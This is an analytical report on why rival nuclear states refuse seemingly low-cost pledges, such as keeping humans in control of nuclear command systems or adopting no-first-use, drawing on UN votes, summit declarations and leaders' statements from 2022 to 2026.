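# Why Rival States Reject Apparently Cheap AI Safety Commitments

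## What makes an AI commitment look cheap

A human-control pledge is a promise that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide on or control the use of nuclear weapons. In recent years nuclear-armed states have made such pledges on their own, proposed them to rivals and voted on them at the United Nations. China, Russia and the United States have also each rejected at least one. The rejections are harder to understand, because no nuclear-armed government argues in public for letting a machine start a nuclear war, and the pledges on offer have required no spending or inspections.

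On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that contain AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom among the nine opponents.

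Yet human control was already American policy when the United States voted against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution's preamble takes note of a 2024 statement by China and the United States on human control, and of the matching French and British policy. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France also delivered for the United States and Britain in the Assembly's disarmament committee on 31 October, the three governments objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence, they repeated their long-standing commitment to human control over every action critical to a decision on nuclear use.

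The roles were reversed two years earlier. Before President Biden met President Xi in November 2023, news reports indicated that the United States wanted an agreement to keep autonomy out of nuclear command, or at least a formal dialogue about it, but it got neither. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* describes the Chinese response as negative, or at least very cautious, and points out that the United States would have given up nothing because it had already made the same promise unilaterally in 2022. A year after that meeting, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Xi agreed with President Trump that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side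 has explained how that understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The same governments, then, accept and refuse promises that look much alike. Their attitude to the bare principle cannot be the whole explanation.

### Three conditions, and the word "apparently"

A commitment is apparently cheap for a state if it requires no spending, involves no inspections, and forbids nothing that outsiders know the state plans to do.

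The 2025 resolution meets all three criteria. On plans, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025), reported no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. On money, the resolution requests none. On inspection, the Assembly only urged nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies and to inform other countries voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security".

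These commitments are only "apparently" cheap because each condition describes only what an outsider can see. A state may have secret plans, or have no plans yet but want to keep its options open. Shanahan expects AI to enter nuclear command systems over the next decade, so a promise that forbids nothing today could forbid a good deal by 2035. A commitment can also have non-financial drawbacks, such as setting a precedent the state will regret. And a pledge without inspectors may still start an argument about why there are none. The definition identifies refusals that need explaining, without implying that the refusing government has made a mistake.

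### Command systems and the human in the loop

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to receive warning, reach decisions and give nuclear orders. It includes the radar that detects a missile launch and the radio link that carries an order to a submarine. According to Shanahan, American doctrine gives these systems five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the president has decided. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more networks, built for intelligence or conventional war, feed into them.

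In China, the term "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition covers a whole set of infrastructure, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. The two governments could therefore sign the same statement about NC3 with different equipment in mind.

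Most discussion of AI in these systems concerns work done well before a launch order. Su and colleagues list strategic warning, targeting and decision support, which includes collecting and analysing data. A promise about the final decision leaves much of this work unrestricted, but a promise about everything that informs the decision might restrict it.

A human in the loop is a person who must act before the machine can go on to the next step. (With a human *on* the loop, the machine goes ahead unless the person intervenes.) The standard example is from 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and indicated an incoming American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. He was in the loop because the warning had to pass through him to reach the people who controlled the weapons, though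 he controlled none himself.

Su and colleagues found no shared definition of the phrase among states, nor of "human control". They also describe automation bias, a problem that a definition alone would not fix. People under pressure tend to accept what a machine recommends and come to take the recommendation for their own judgement. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is still formally in the loop, and a government could honestly say so.

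### No first use

No first use (NFU) is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. China and India have such a policy. If a foreign army with only conventional weapons were defeating China, the promise would still rule out a nuclear response.

The United States has not made this promise. Under its policy of extended deterrence, it promises to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. It wants adversaries to believe that a large conventional attack on an ally could bring a nuclear response.

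Whether a commitment is cheap depends on who is making it, as a no-first-use (NFU) pledge shows. A written NFU pledge would require no spending and could be made without inspections. It would forbid nothing in Beijing's declared plans, so for Beijing it is apparently cheap. For Washington, it fails the first condition because it would remove an option that American governments have deliberately kept. A Chinese official could therefore see NFU as obviously cheap, just as an American official might see a commitment to human control.

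NFU and NC3 also depend on each other. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's rocket force, as writing that China can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. A state that retaliates that early has to trust its sensors. If the alarm is false, it will have struck first and broken its NFU pledge.

### Verification

Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreement, by inspection, sensors, records or intelligence. The United States said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that verification is meant to help prevent one side from cheating to gain a strategic advantage and to build confidence among the parties. It was explaining its vote against a UN expert group on verification that it considered too expensive.

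Satellites can photograph missile silos, so other states could partly verify a limit on their number without anyone's permission. Washington has cited China's new silos as evidence of a change in Chinese nuclear posture. A pledge to keep humans in control is harder to verify because it depends on software, written procedures and what crews do in practice. Governments keep all of that inside isolated, secret networks, and a satellite can't show whether an officer weighs an alarm or merely confirms it.

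This is also why the voluntary reports in the 2025 resolution are not verification. A state that publishes its doctrine tells other states what it wants them to believe. That can be useful, but they still have to trust that the report is true.

### Political statements and binding treaties

A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that join it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, is the main example in the nuclear field. To join a treaty, a government must usually ratify it as well as sign it, often with its parliament's consent. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 95 signatories but only 74 parties by October 2025. The nuclear-armed states have not joined, so none of its prohibitions apply to them.

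A government that breaks a political statement loses credibility and may annoy its partners, but it does not break the law. The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 is political, and so is the agreement between China and the United States to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September. (Diplomats call such a channel a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces.) The General Assembly's resolution on human control is also political, even though its first operative verb is "demands".

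Governments are wary even of texts that cannot bind them. In their joint explanation of October 2025, France, Britain and the United States denied that the prohibition treaty contributes in any way to customary international law, the body of rules that grows out of what states do and accept as law. Customary law can bind states that never signed anything, so the denial makes sense only if the three governments think that repeated statements can become binding. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats raised a similar worry about a companion resolution on military AI in general, which was also non-binding. They said it risked a start towards a "global governance regime" for the technology. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, explains the votes against the human-control text in the same way, saying that even a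 non-binding resolution can create expectations about conduct and that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against this.

States also disagree elsewhere about moving from political to legal commitments. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 ended in an agreement that left open whether future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from large arms producers including the United States and Russia. In the same month, Mexico was still promoting an international initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026).

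### Five candidate explanations

Why, then, would a government refuse a promise that forbids nothing it is known to want, costs no money and brings no inspectors?

1. The state wants the forbidden option. It may be developing a system that reacts faster than people can, or it may want the freedom to develop one if a rival does.
2. The promise has hidden costs. Its wording may reach useful software that has nothing to do with launching weapons, or it may set a precedent for wider controls.
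3. The state distrusts the promise or its proposer. The pledge may be cheap talk, a statement that costs the same to make whether or not the speaker means it; or officials may value the proposal less simply because an adversary made it, a tendency that psychologists call reactive devaluation.
4. The signature is worth more as a bargaining chip. Under issue linkage, a state makes agreement on one matter depend on concessions in another, and it cannot sell later what it has given away now.
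5. Checks would expose one side more. Any check strong enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets (the transparency-security trade-off), and a state that relies on concealment to protect a small arsenal has more to lose from that than a state with a large one.

In practice, these reasons probably combine. Lawfare offers several for the Chinese response of 2023: low trust, a proposal that came from an adversary, no new American concessions, and a promise that would be very hard to verify. The reasons can also reinforce one another. A government that distrusts its rival will worry more about every secret that a check might reveal.

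States that vote the same way may also have different motives. Russia, by RSIS's account, opposed the 2025 resolution because it thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first, a very different objection from the Western complaint that AI's benefits were neglected. Pakistan, which abstained, objected among other things that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and what they disclose about them. These are all reasons that governments chose to give in public, and a state that wanted the forbidden option would be unlikely to say so in an explanation of vote.

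The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Better wording may remove a hidden burden, but it won't persuade a government that wants the forbidden weapon. A neutral proposer may help if the problem is distrust, but not if the government is holding out for something in return. The later steps test the five explanations against the record, starting with whether the promises that states refused were the same as the ones they accepted.

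## Compare the texts that were refused with those that were accepted

The promises that governments refused were mostly broader than the ones they accepted. Most of the refused promises also came from large gatherings of states, while the accepted ones came from talks between two leaders. This pattern fits China fairly well and the United States less well. Russia can't be compared this way because it has accepted no joint text on the subject.

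### How much a pledge covers

Suppose a computer program sorts radar returns and labels one of them a missile. An officer passes on the warning, the president decides to retaliate, and a network carries the order to a submarine. A pledge about the decision to use nuclear weapons covers only the president's choice. If the pledge extends to all actions that inform or execute the decision, it also covers passing on the warning and sending the order, at least where those steps count as critical. A pledge about whole NC3 systems covers the radar software and the network, even when nobody is deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

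Governments have used all three scopes since 2022, often under the same label of "human control".

### From the allied paper of 2022 to the Lima statement

Britain began in June 2022, when its defence AI strategy promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. In August, Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions on nuclear use, in a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Arms Control Association quotes this wording in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, its fact sheet on the nuclear states' positions. The joint promise is the middle one in scope. The three governments were describing their own policy, so no other state had to accept or refuse it.

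The American commitment has survived a change of president since then, but its scope has varied. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 kept both verbs, "informing" and "executing". In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress asked only for "positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions, which leaves out the warning and analysis that come before them. The Trump administration restored "informing" in its report to the 2026 NPT review conference and promised a human in the loop "in all cases".

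In February 2023 the State Department tried to make the national promise international by including the allied sentence on nuclear weapons in a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. It had removed that sentence by November, when Washington announced the first states to endorse the declaration. Dozens of states joined the shorter version, but China and Russia did not. The deletion is weak evidence about nuclear rivals, because most of the states Washington was trying to recruit have no nuclear weapons. Some of them may have disliked a sentence that treats nuclear use as an ordinary sovereign decision.

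Biden raised the matter with Xi that same month, without success. Press reports do not make clear whether the American offer covered only the launch decision or also the systems behind it. This uncertainty affects any comparison with what Xi accepted a year later.

In May 2024 the United States made a smaller request when Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, invited China and Russia to make their own statements matching those of the United States, France and Britain, The News International reported. He said such a statement would be welcome among the "P5", the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. The P5 sponsor a dialogue on nuclear risk between experts and young scholars, which dates from 2009, but it did not cover AI and nuclear weapons, according to a policy briefing by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced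 technology.

The next multilateral text was the "Blueprint for Action", issued in September 2024 at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. The blueprint called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement, then repeated the allies' 2022 wording almost verbatim. The Future of Life Institute counts 60 signatories, including the United States, Britain and France. Pakistan also endorsed it, but China and Russia did not.

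China had endorsed the outcome of the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, but it did not endorse the document from Seoul, a later summit in the same series. The Hague text was a short, general call to action with no sentence on nuclear weapons. The nuclear sentence in the Seoul document may explain China's refusal, but that document was also longer and more specific about conventional forces, so Beijing may have objected to something else in it.

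On 16 November 2024, two months after Seoul, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording has the narrowest scope of the three and omits "informing", "executing" and "involvement". The commitment was new for China and gave Washington roughly what Dean had asked for in May, though in narrower terms than the allies had used for their own commitment.

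### What the General Assembly asked for

Mexico drafted resolution 80/23 and began consultations on it in July 2025. When Mexico introduced the draft on 30 October, it stressed that the resolution would not create any new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record of the disarmament committee's debate.

The preamble quotes the Lima sentence and the allied formula, both of which are narrower in scope than the first operative paragraph. That paragraph demands "human control and oversight" over the "command, control and communications systems" of nuclear weapons, whether or not they contain AI. The second paragraph, which urges nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies, calls for the systems to remain under human control and oversight and not to "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A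 government content with Lima could easily accept the language on autonomous decisions, but it would have to think harder about the language on control and oversight, and about the demand in the first paragraph.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. Russia, the three Western allies, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. RSIS notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained. All 118 votes in favour therefore came from states that would not have to change a nuclear command system. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists this divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the resolution's main limits, along with rivalry and uneven national commitments.

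Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States as the states that requested votes on the resolution or parts of it. Two paragraphs were voted on separately. The Assembly kept the paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses, including malfunction, intrusion and hallucination, by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. It kept the paragraph putting the subject on the following year's agenda by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. There was no separate vote on the demand for human control. This is consistent with opponents objecting more to the surrounding text than to the principle of human control, though a government that plans to reject the whole resolution has little reason to request a separate vote on the first paragraph, which contains that demand.

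#### The American, British and French explanation

France, speaking for the three allies, complained that the resolution neglected AI's benefits, and the complaint has some basis. The resolution mentions opportunities only for verifying and accounting for nuclear disarmament, not for warning, communications or decisions. Four days earlier, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) had listed the benefits Washington had in mind, such as better situational awareness for commanders and fewer unintended harms in conflict.

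Australia made nearly the same complaint and voted yes. Its delegate said the text would have been better with more balance and more reference to opportunities, but welcomed the signal it sent about human control. The objection alone therefore cannot explain a vote against. Australia has no nuclear weapons, and the lack of a paragraph on benefits may matter more to a state whose own systems the text covers.

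The United States also objected more broadly to the UN as the forum. When it voted against the companion resolution on military AI in general, it declared that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and that it welcomed engagement outside the UN. It gave this explanation only for its vote on the companion resolution, not for its vote on 80/23. Still, a government that holds this view has a reason to oppose any UN resolution on the subject, however carefully Mexico drafted it. Klare points out that the United States had voted for a similar general resolution in 2024, under the previous administration.

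France and Britain are harder to explain this way. According to the United Nations, only five states voted against the companion resolution and five abstained, and neither country was among them. Both could accept a UN text on military AI, so they seem to have objected to the other resolution specifically.

#### The Russian explanation

On 30 October, before the vote, Russia explained its opposition to the draft and urged other states to vote against it. It argued that the nuclear uses of AI should not be separated from the wider subject of strategic stability, the overall balance that keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another. It also called the initiative "clearly premature", arguing that any commitment would be open to "varied interpretations" until states agreed on definitions of artificial intelligence and human control.

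The argument about definitions is serious because states have no shared definitions, and Russia had made it before. In comments to the UN that followed a resolution of December 2024, Russia accepted human control over AI-equipped weapons as an important constraint but opposed writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Yet its report to the 2026 NPT review conference assured other states that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, which is at least as vague as Mexico's wording. Russia was evidently willing to use undefined terms when it had chosen them and could decide what they meant. The United States did much the same when it repeated its own formula while voting against Mexico's.

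#### China's abstention

China's abstention is more ambiguous than a vote against. One possible reason for it is a concern China raised in the committee about a different draft, Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament. China objected to turning transparency measures into uniform standards and said that each country should take such measures voluntarily, according to its own conditions. Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that explain how they keep control. The request is voluntary, which may be why China did not vote no, but this is an inference from its position on another text.

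Broad wording alone does not seem to deter China. In a white paper on arms control published in November 2025, between the committee stage and the final vote, China wrote that it was essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". That wording goes well beyond the Lima sentence. India, which also abstained on 80/23, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control.

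The UN General Assembly put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether members voted on a successor text that autumn, so the 2025 vote count may not be the latest.

### A Coruña, Washington and Shenzhen

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only about 35 of the 85 participating states endorsed its declaration, compared with 60 at the Seoul summit seventeen months earlier. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña text. Because the declaration dealt with military AI in general and had no legal force, the result is weak evidence about nuclear weapons in particular. But the United States had signed in Seoul, so its refusal to sign a voluntary text from the same series of meetings does show that its position had changed.

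On 24 September 2026 Xi visited the White House and said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's wish, posted online the same day, to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's official account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. The Lima pledge had also used the phrase "human control", but about a nuclear decision rather than the development of AI. Xi's remark therefore neither extends nor confirms the nuclear pledge, and Trump's coolness towards the remark was not a refusal of that pledge.

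The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described their understanding in three ways on CNBC the next day, as quoted by Lawder and Chiacu. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. None of them mentions nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would count as a major military operation. A human who is "involved" may also have much less power than a human in control.

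There is no confirmation that Beijing describes the meeting in the same way. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent said, but they concern AI in general and do not amount to an agreement about military operations. For now, the understanding is best treated as an American official's account of an oral agreement, and as weaker evidence than Lima, where both governments affirmed the same sentence.

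### The texts side by side

| Text or offer | Proposer and forum | Scope | Checks | Who accepted | Who refused or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, August 2022 | US, Britain and France, at the NPT review conference | All critical actions informing or executing the decision | None | Its three authors | Nobody was asked |
| US declaration, February 2023 | US, for endorsement by other states | As in 2022; nuclear sentence gone by November | None | Dozens of states, without the nuclear sentence | China, Russia |
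| Offer to China, November 2023 | US, around a leaders' meeting | Autonomy in nuclear command; exact wording unknown | None reported | US | China |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | REAIM summit | As in 2022, within a text on all military AI | None | 60 states, including US, Britain, France and Pakistan | China, Russia |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | US and China, at a leaders' meeting | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None | US, China | Nobody else was asked |
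| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Mexico, in the General Assembly | Whole NC3 systems | Voluntary reports | 118 states, none nuclear-armed | Against: 9, including US, Russia, France and Britain. Abstaining: 44, including China |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | REAIM summit | Military AI in general | Voluntary | About 35 of 85 states | US, China |
| White House remarks, September 2026 | Xi, at a leaders' meeting | The development of AI in general | None | No joint pledge | Trump resisted limits on AI |
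| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US and China, at a leaders' meeting | Major military actions, by Bessent's account | None published | US, China, by Bessent's account | Nobody else was asked |

### What went with acceptance

China is the clearest case. It turned down or stayed out of the 2023 offer, the Seoul Blueprint and the A Coruña declaration, and it abstained on 80/23. It accepted the Lima sentence and, if Bessent is right, the Shenzhen understanding. Both acceptances came from meetings between presidents, and both texts were short.

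A meeting between presidents was not enough to secure agreement, though, because the American offer of November 2023 was also meant for one and failed. The same two leaders met in Lima, which makes the two cases useful to compare. The wording may have narrowed in between, which would support the idea that scope matters. But officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, and Biden had only two months left in office by the time of Lima. Any of these changes could explain the different outcome. Chinese experts have offered their own explanations, which are better covered with the diagnosis of the refusal.

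Wording alone does not easily explain the American record. In Seoul, the United States signed a fairly wide text in a large forum. Fifteen months later it voted against Resolution 80/23, which was wider still, but two other things had also changed. A new administration openly hostile to global rules on AI had taken office, and the text was now Mexico's, whereas the Seoul sentence was the allies' own. A government knows what its own wording permits because its lawyers wrote it. Reactive devaluation may also have played a part. France and Britain voted the same way as the United States on 80/23 without a comparable change of policy on the UN's role, so American politics cannot be the full explanation either.

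Narrowness doesn't easily explain Shenzhen either, though for a different reason. By Bessent's account the subject was far wider than nuclear weapons, and both sides still agreed. The companion resolution at the UN also had a wide subject, and it passed by 167 votes to 5. But both texts demand little, since one calls for a human to be "involved" and the other for informal discussions in Geneva. So "narrow" probably has to describe both how much of the military a text covers and how much it requires there. Lima covers one decision and requires control over it. Resolution 80/23 covers entire systems and requires both control and oversight, so it is the broadest and most demanding text of the series.

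On this record, a designer's best guess would be a short text that makes a limited demand and is discussed privately between leaders. This is uncertain because China has accepted only two joint texts, one of which is supported by a single American interview, and Russia has accepted none. The likely causes of acceptance also occurred together. The Lima sentence has never had its own vote at the UN, and no summit is known to have considered the wording of 80/23, so nobody can say whether the wording or the setting mattered more.

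The record also makes leaders' meetings look more successful than they are. The UN publishes every vote against a resolution, while a proposal that fails in private talks usually stays unknown unless someone tells a journalist, as happened in 2023. The narrow wording of the Lima text may also have been a result of China's agreement rather than its cause, if officials cut the text to one sentence because they had already learned that China would accept that much.

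A new vote would distinguish between these explanations better than any further study of the old votes. A state could propose the Lima sentence alone, without a preamble about AI's defects and without adding the topic to next year's agenda. China and the United States would then have to support a promise they have already made to each other or explain what was wrong with making it at the UN.

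## Work out what the promise costs the other side

Two governments that sign the same pledge can give up very different things. The record on AI pledges is too short to show this clearly. Nuclear no first use (NFU) is a better guide because governments have debated it for decades and published their reasons for refusing it.

### China's offer of 2024

In July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry published its *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, which encouraged the four other nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT to conclude a mutual no-first-use (NFU) treaty with China or issue a political statement instead. Each party would promise never to use nuclear weapons first against another party, "at any time and under any circumstances", and would support a separate treaty to protect states without nuclear weapons. The NFU treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, but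 a party could withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

*Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (Woolf, Sokov and Dai, 2024), a report from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, contains assessments of the offer by an American, a Russian and a Chinese expert. The American, Amy Woolf, observes that China did not ask anyone to change their forces, plans or procedures, and concludes that the proposal amounts to a simple statement of intent. China has made the same promise on its own since its first nuclear test in 1964.

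China has repeatedly proposed no first use (NFU). It sent the other four governments a draft treaty in 1994 and revived the idea at an NPT meeting in August 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2024). In the *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2026), China repeated the call at the NPT review conference in April 2026. A week later, the conference president included a call for NFU declarations in the first draft of the final document, according to *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026), a report by the British campaign group Salisbury CND. The conference failed over Iran, as Goodman explains in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), so its failure is not evidence about NFU. In October, China's disarmament ambassador repeated the call at the UN, according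 to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：核武器用不得 核战争打不得* (2026).

### The American refusal and extended deterrence

Extended deterrence relies on the fear that a conventional attack on an ally could bring a nuclear response. After a no-first-use pledge, an attacker could worry much less about that response, as long as it used no nuclear weapons itself. The ally would notice this and might decide it needed its own nuclear weapons.

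This is the extended-deterrence argument against NFU. Asma Khalid, an independent researcher, warns that Japan and South Korea could leave the NPT if the United States ended extended deterrence altogether. An NFU pledge would probably alarm them less, because the United States could still respond to a nuclear attack on an ally with nuclear weapons.

American governments of both parties have accepted the argument. The Biden administration's review of nuclear policy rejected NFU because it "would result in an unacceptable level of risk", according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The reason was that adversaries' non-nuclear weapons could do "strategic level damage" to the United States and its allies, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. The review also rejected "sole purpose", a policy under which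 nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer a nuclear attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy* reports that Biden had favoured sole purpose as a candidate, but allies in Europe and the Indo-Pacific pressed him not to adopt it. Earlier reviews under Obama and Trump had reached the same result, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*.

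Woolf also argues that NFU could make war more likely. The possibility of nuclear use makes governments cautious in a crisis, she writes, and without it a regional war might start more easily and grow more intense, until one side used nuclear weapons. Marshall Billingslea, arms control envoy in Trump's first term, made much the same argument to The Washington Times (2024), and added that there were scenarios in which the United States might use nuclear weapons first.

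Keeping the option also carries risks. Gareth Evans, a former foreign minister of Australia, which is an American ally, argued in April 2026 that an adversary who fears a first strike may strike first, or keep its forces on such high alert that an error could launch them. Salisbury CND quotes his argument at length. Neither side can settle this from experience, because nobody has fought such a war. To judge the refusal, we only need to know that American officials and many allies believe the option protects them.

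#### The charge that the offer is a distraction

In August 2024, a State Department official told The Washington Times that China's "rapid and opaque buildup" called its objectives into question, and that its proposal looked like an attempt to "deflect responsibility" for refusing serious talks. The Pentagon expected China's stockpile, once about 250 warheads, to reach 1,500 by 2035.

The timing gives the charge some support. China had discussed arms control with American officials in November 2023 and then declined to schedule another meeting. An NFU proposal let Beijing appear active while avoiding questions about its own missiles. But China had proposed an NFU agreement at the UN in 1982 and drafted a treaty in 1994, long before the build-up, so it did not invent the idea as cover, though it may have revived it for that purpose.

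Even if the charge is true, it does not explain why the United States refused. Washington had already declined to adopt sole purpose in 2010, before Xi came to power and the build-up gathered pace. A smaller Chinese arsenal would remove one American complaint and leave the problem of defending allies where it was. (Whether adversaries believe China's pledge is a separate question.)

### Russia's change of mind

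The Soviet Union adopted a no-first-use policy in 1982, and Russia abandoned it in 1993. In the IISS report, Sokov attributes the change to the weakness of Russia's conventional forces after the Soviet collapse. Russia wanted the threat of nuclear use to deter the stronger conventional forces of the United States and NATO. Its military doctrine of 2000 allowed limited nuclear use if an enemy tried to exploit conventional superiority in a regional war, and later versions have kept that position.

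In September 1994, Russia and China promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. Russia had just withdrawn the same promise from everyone else, but a pledge to China still left it free to threaten NATO with first use. How much a state gives up by making a promise therefore depends on whom the promise protects, as well as on which state makes it and when.

Russia has not openly refused the 2024 proposal, though it conflicts with Russian doctrine, because Moscow needs Chinese support against the West and does not want to offend Beijing. Sokov expected Russia to explain its position to Beijing in private and let the Western powers take the blame. In line with this, Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, found "grains of reason" in the proposal and said that further steps depended on the Western response. Sokov also noted that if Washington began to support no first use,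 Russia would have to choose between its doctrine and its partner. Counting only open refusals therefore misses states that rely on another government to refuse for them.

### What the Chinese case leaves unanswered

Dai, who wrote the Chinese section of the IISS report, argues that nuclear war among the five states would never break out if none of them used nuclear weapons first. He also expects smaller benefits before complete trust exists, because Russia and the United States might stop planning to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, and non-nuclear states would feel safer. Dai sees a joint political statement as "theoretically low-hanging fruit" and points out that the five leaders agreed in January 2022 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

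That earlier statement is weak support for his case. A government can say that nobody would win a nuclear war and still threaten to start one to prevent a conventional defeat, whereas a no-first-use pledge would require it to give up that threat.

Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, makes a more detailed case in *Why a substantive and verifiable no-first-use treaty for nuclear weapons is possible* (2024). He proposes adding real restrictions to the promise. A treaty could ban nuclear landmines and neutron bombs, which are better suited to battlefield use than to retaliation, and could prohibit governments from threatening first use. He also notes that the United States long promised not to use chemical weapons first, and that Roosevelt stated this categorically in 1943.

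The chemical precedent shows that a great power can accept such a promise, but the United States probably gave up much less by making it than it would with a nuclear one. Washington had other ways to defend its allies against an army, and it regards nuclear weapons as the last of them. Li answers the complaint that nobody could trust or verify the promise, but leaves American experts and lawmakers to debate whether the United States needs the option of first use. So the best version of the Chinese case hardly addresses the main thing the United States would give up.

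Li's additions would also require states to give up more. As China drafted it, the treaty would leave every weapon in place, and Woolf thinks it would reduce the danger of war very little. Bans on particular weapons and changes to war plans would make it more useful, but she expects all five states to hesitate over changes that stop them from launching promptly. Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, considers an American declaration unlikely and suggests that both countries reduce their reliance on first use in practice and talk about it, without waiting for a joint promise.

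When Beijing is the one being asked for a commitment, it understands that the burden can be unequal. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador rejected three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia as unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible, because China's forces were not on the same scale as theirs. According to Xinhua's report on the speech, *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026), he also repeated China's objection to uniform transparency standards and attacked NATO's extended deterrence as continuing nuclear proliferation. An American official who hears that attack will see any damage a no-first-use pledge might do to alliances as intended.

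Each side tends to treat the other's position as proof of hostile plans. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, writes that Chinese analysts judge a nuclear strategy partly by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats. By that measure, the American refusal to rule out first use is aggressive. Washington sees itself as keeping that option for extreme circumstances, and believes that what it mainly has to deter is Chinese first use.

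### Putting a price on an option

An option, like insurance, is valuable even if its owner never expects to use it. A rough estimate of the loss from giving up an option is the chance that the state will need it multiplied by how much it would then help. The state can weigh that loss against the benefit of its rival's matching restraint.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that State A has a 10% chance of needing an option worth 100. State B has the same chance, but it has a substitute that would provide nine-tenths of that value, so the option adds only 10.

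| Illustrative values | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of needing the option | 10% | 10% |
| What the option adds when needed | 100 | 10 |
| Expected cost of giving it up | 10 | 1 |
| Benefit of the rival's matching restraint | 3 | 3 |
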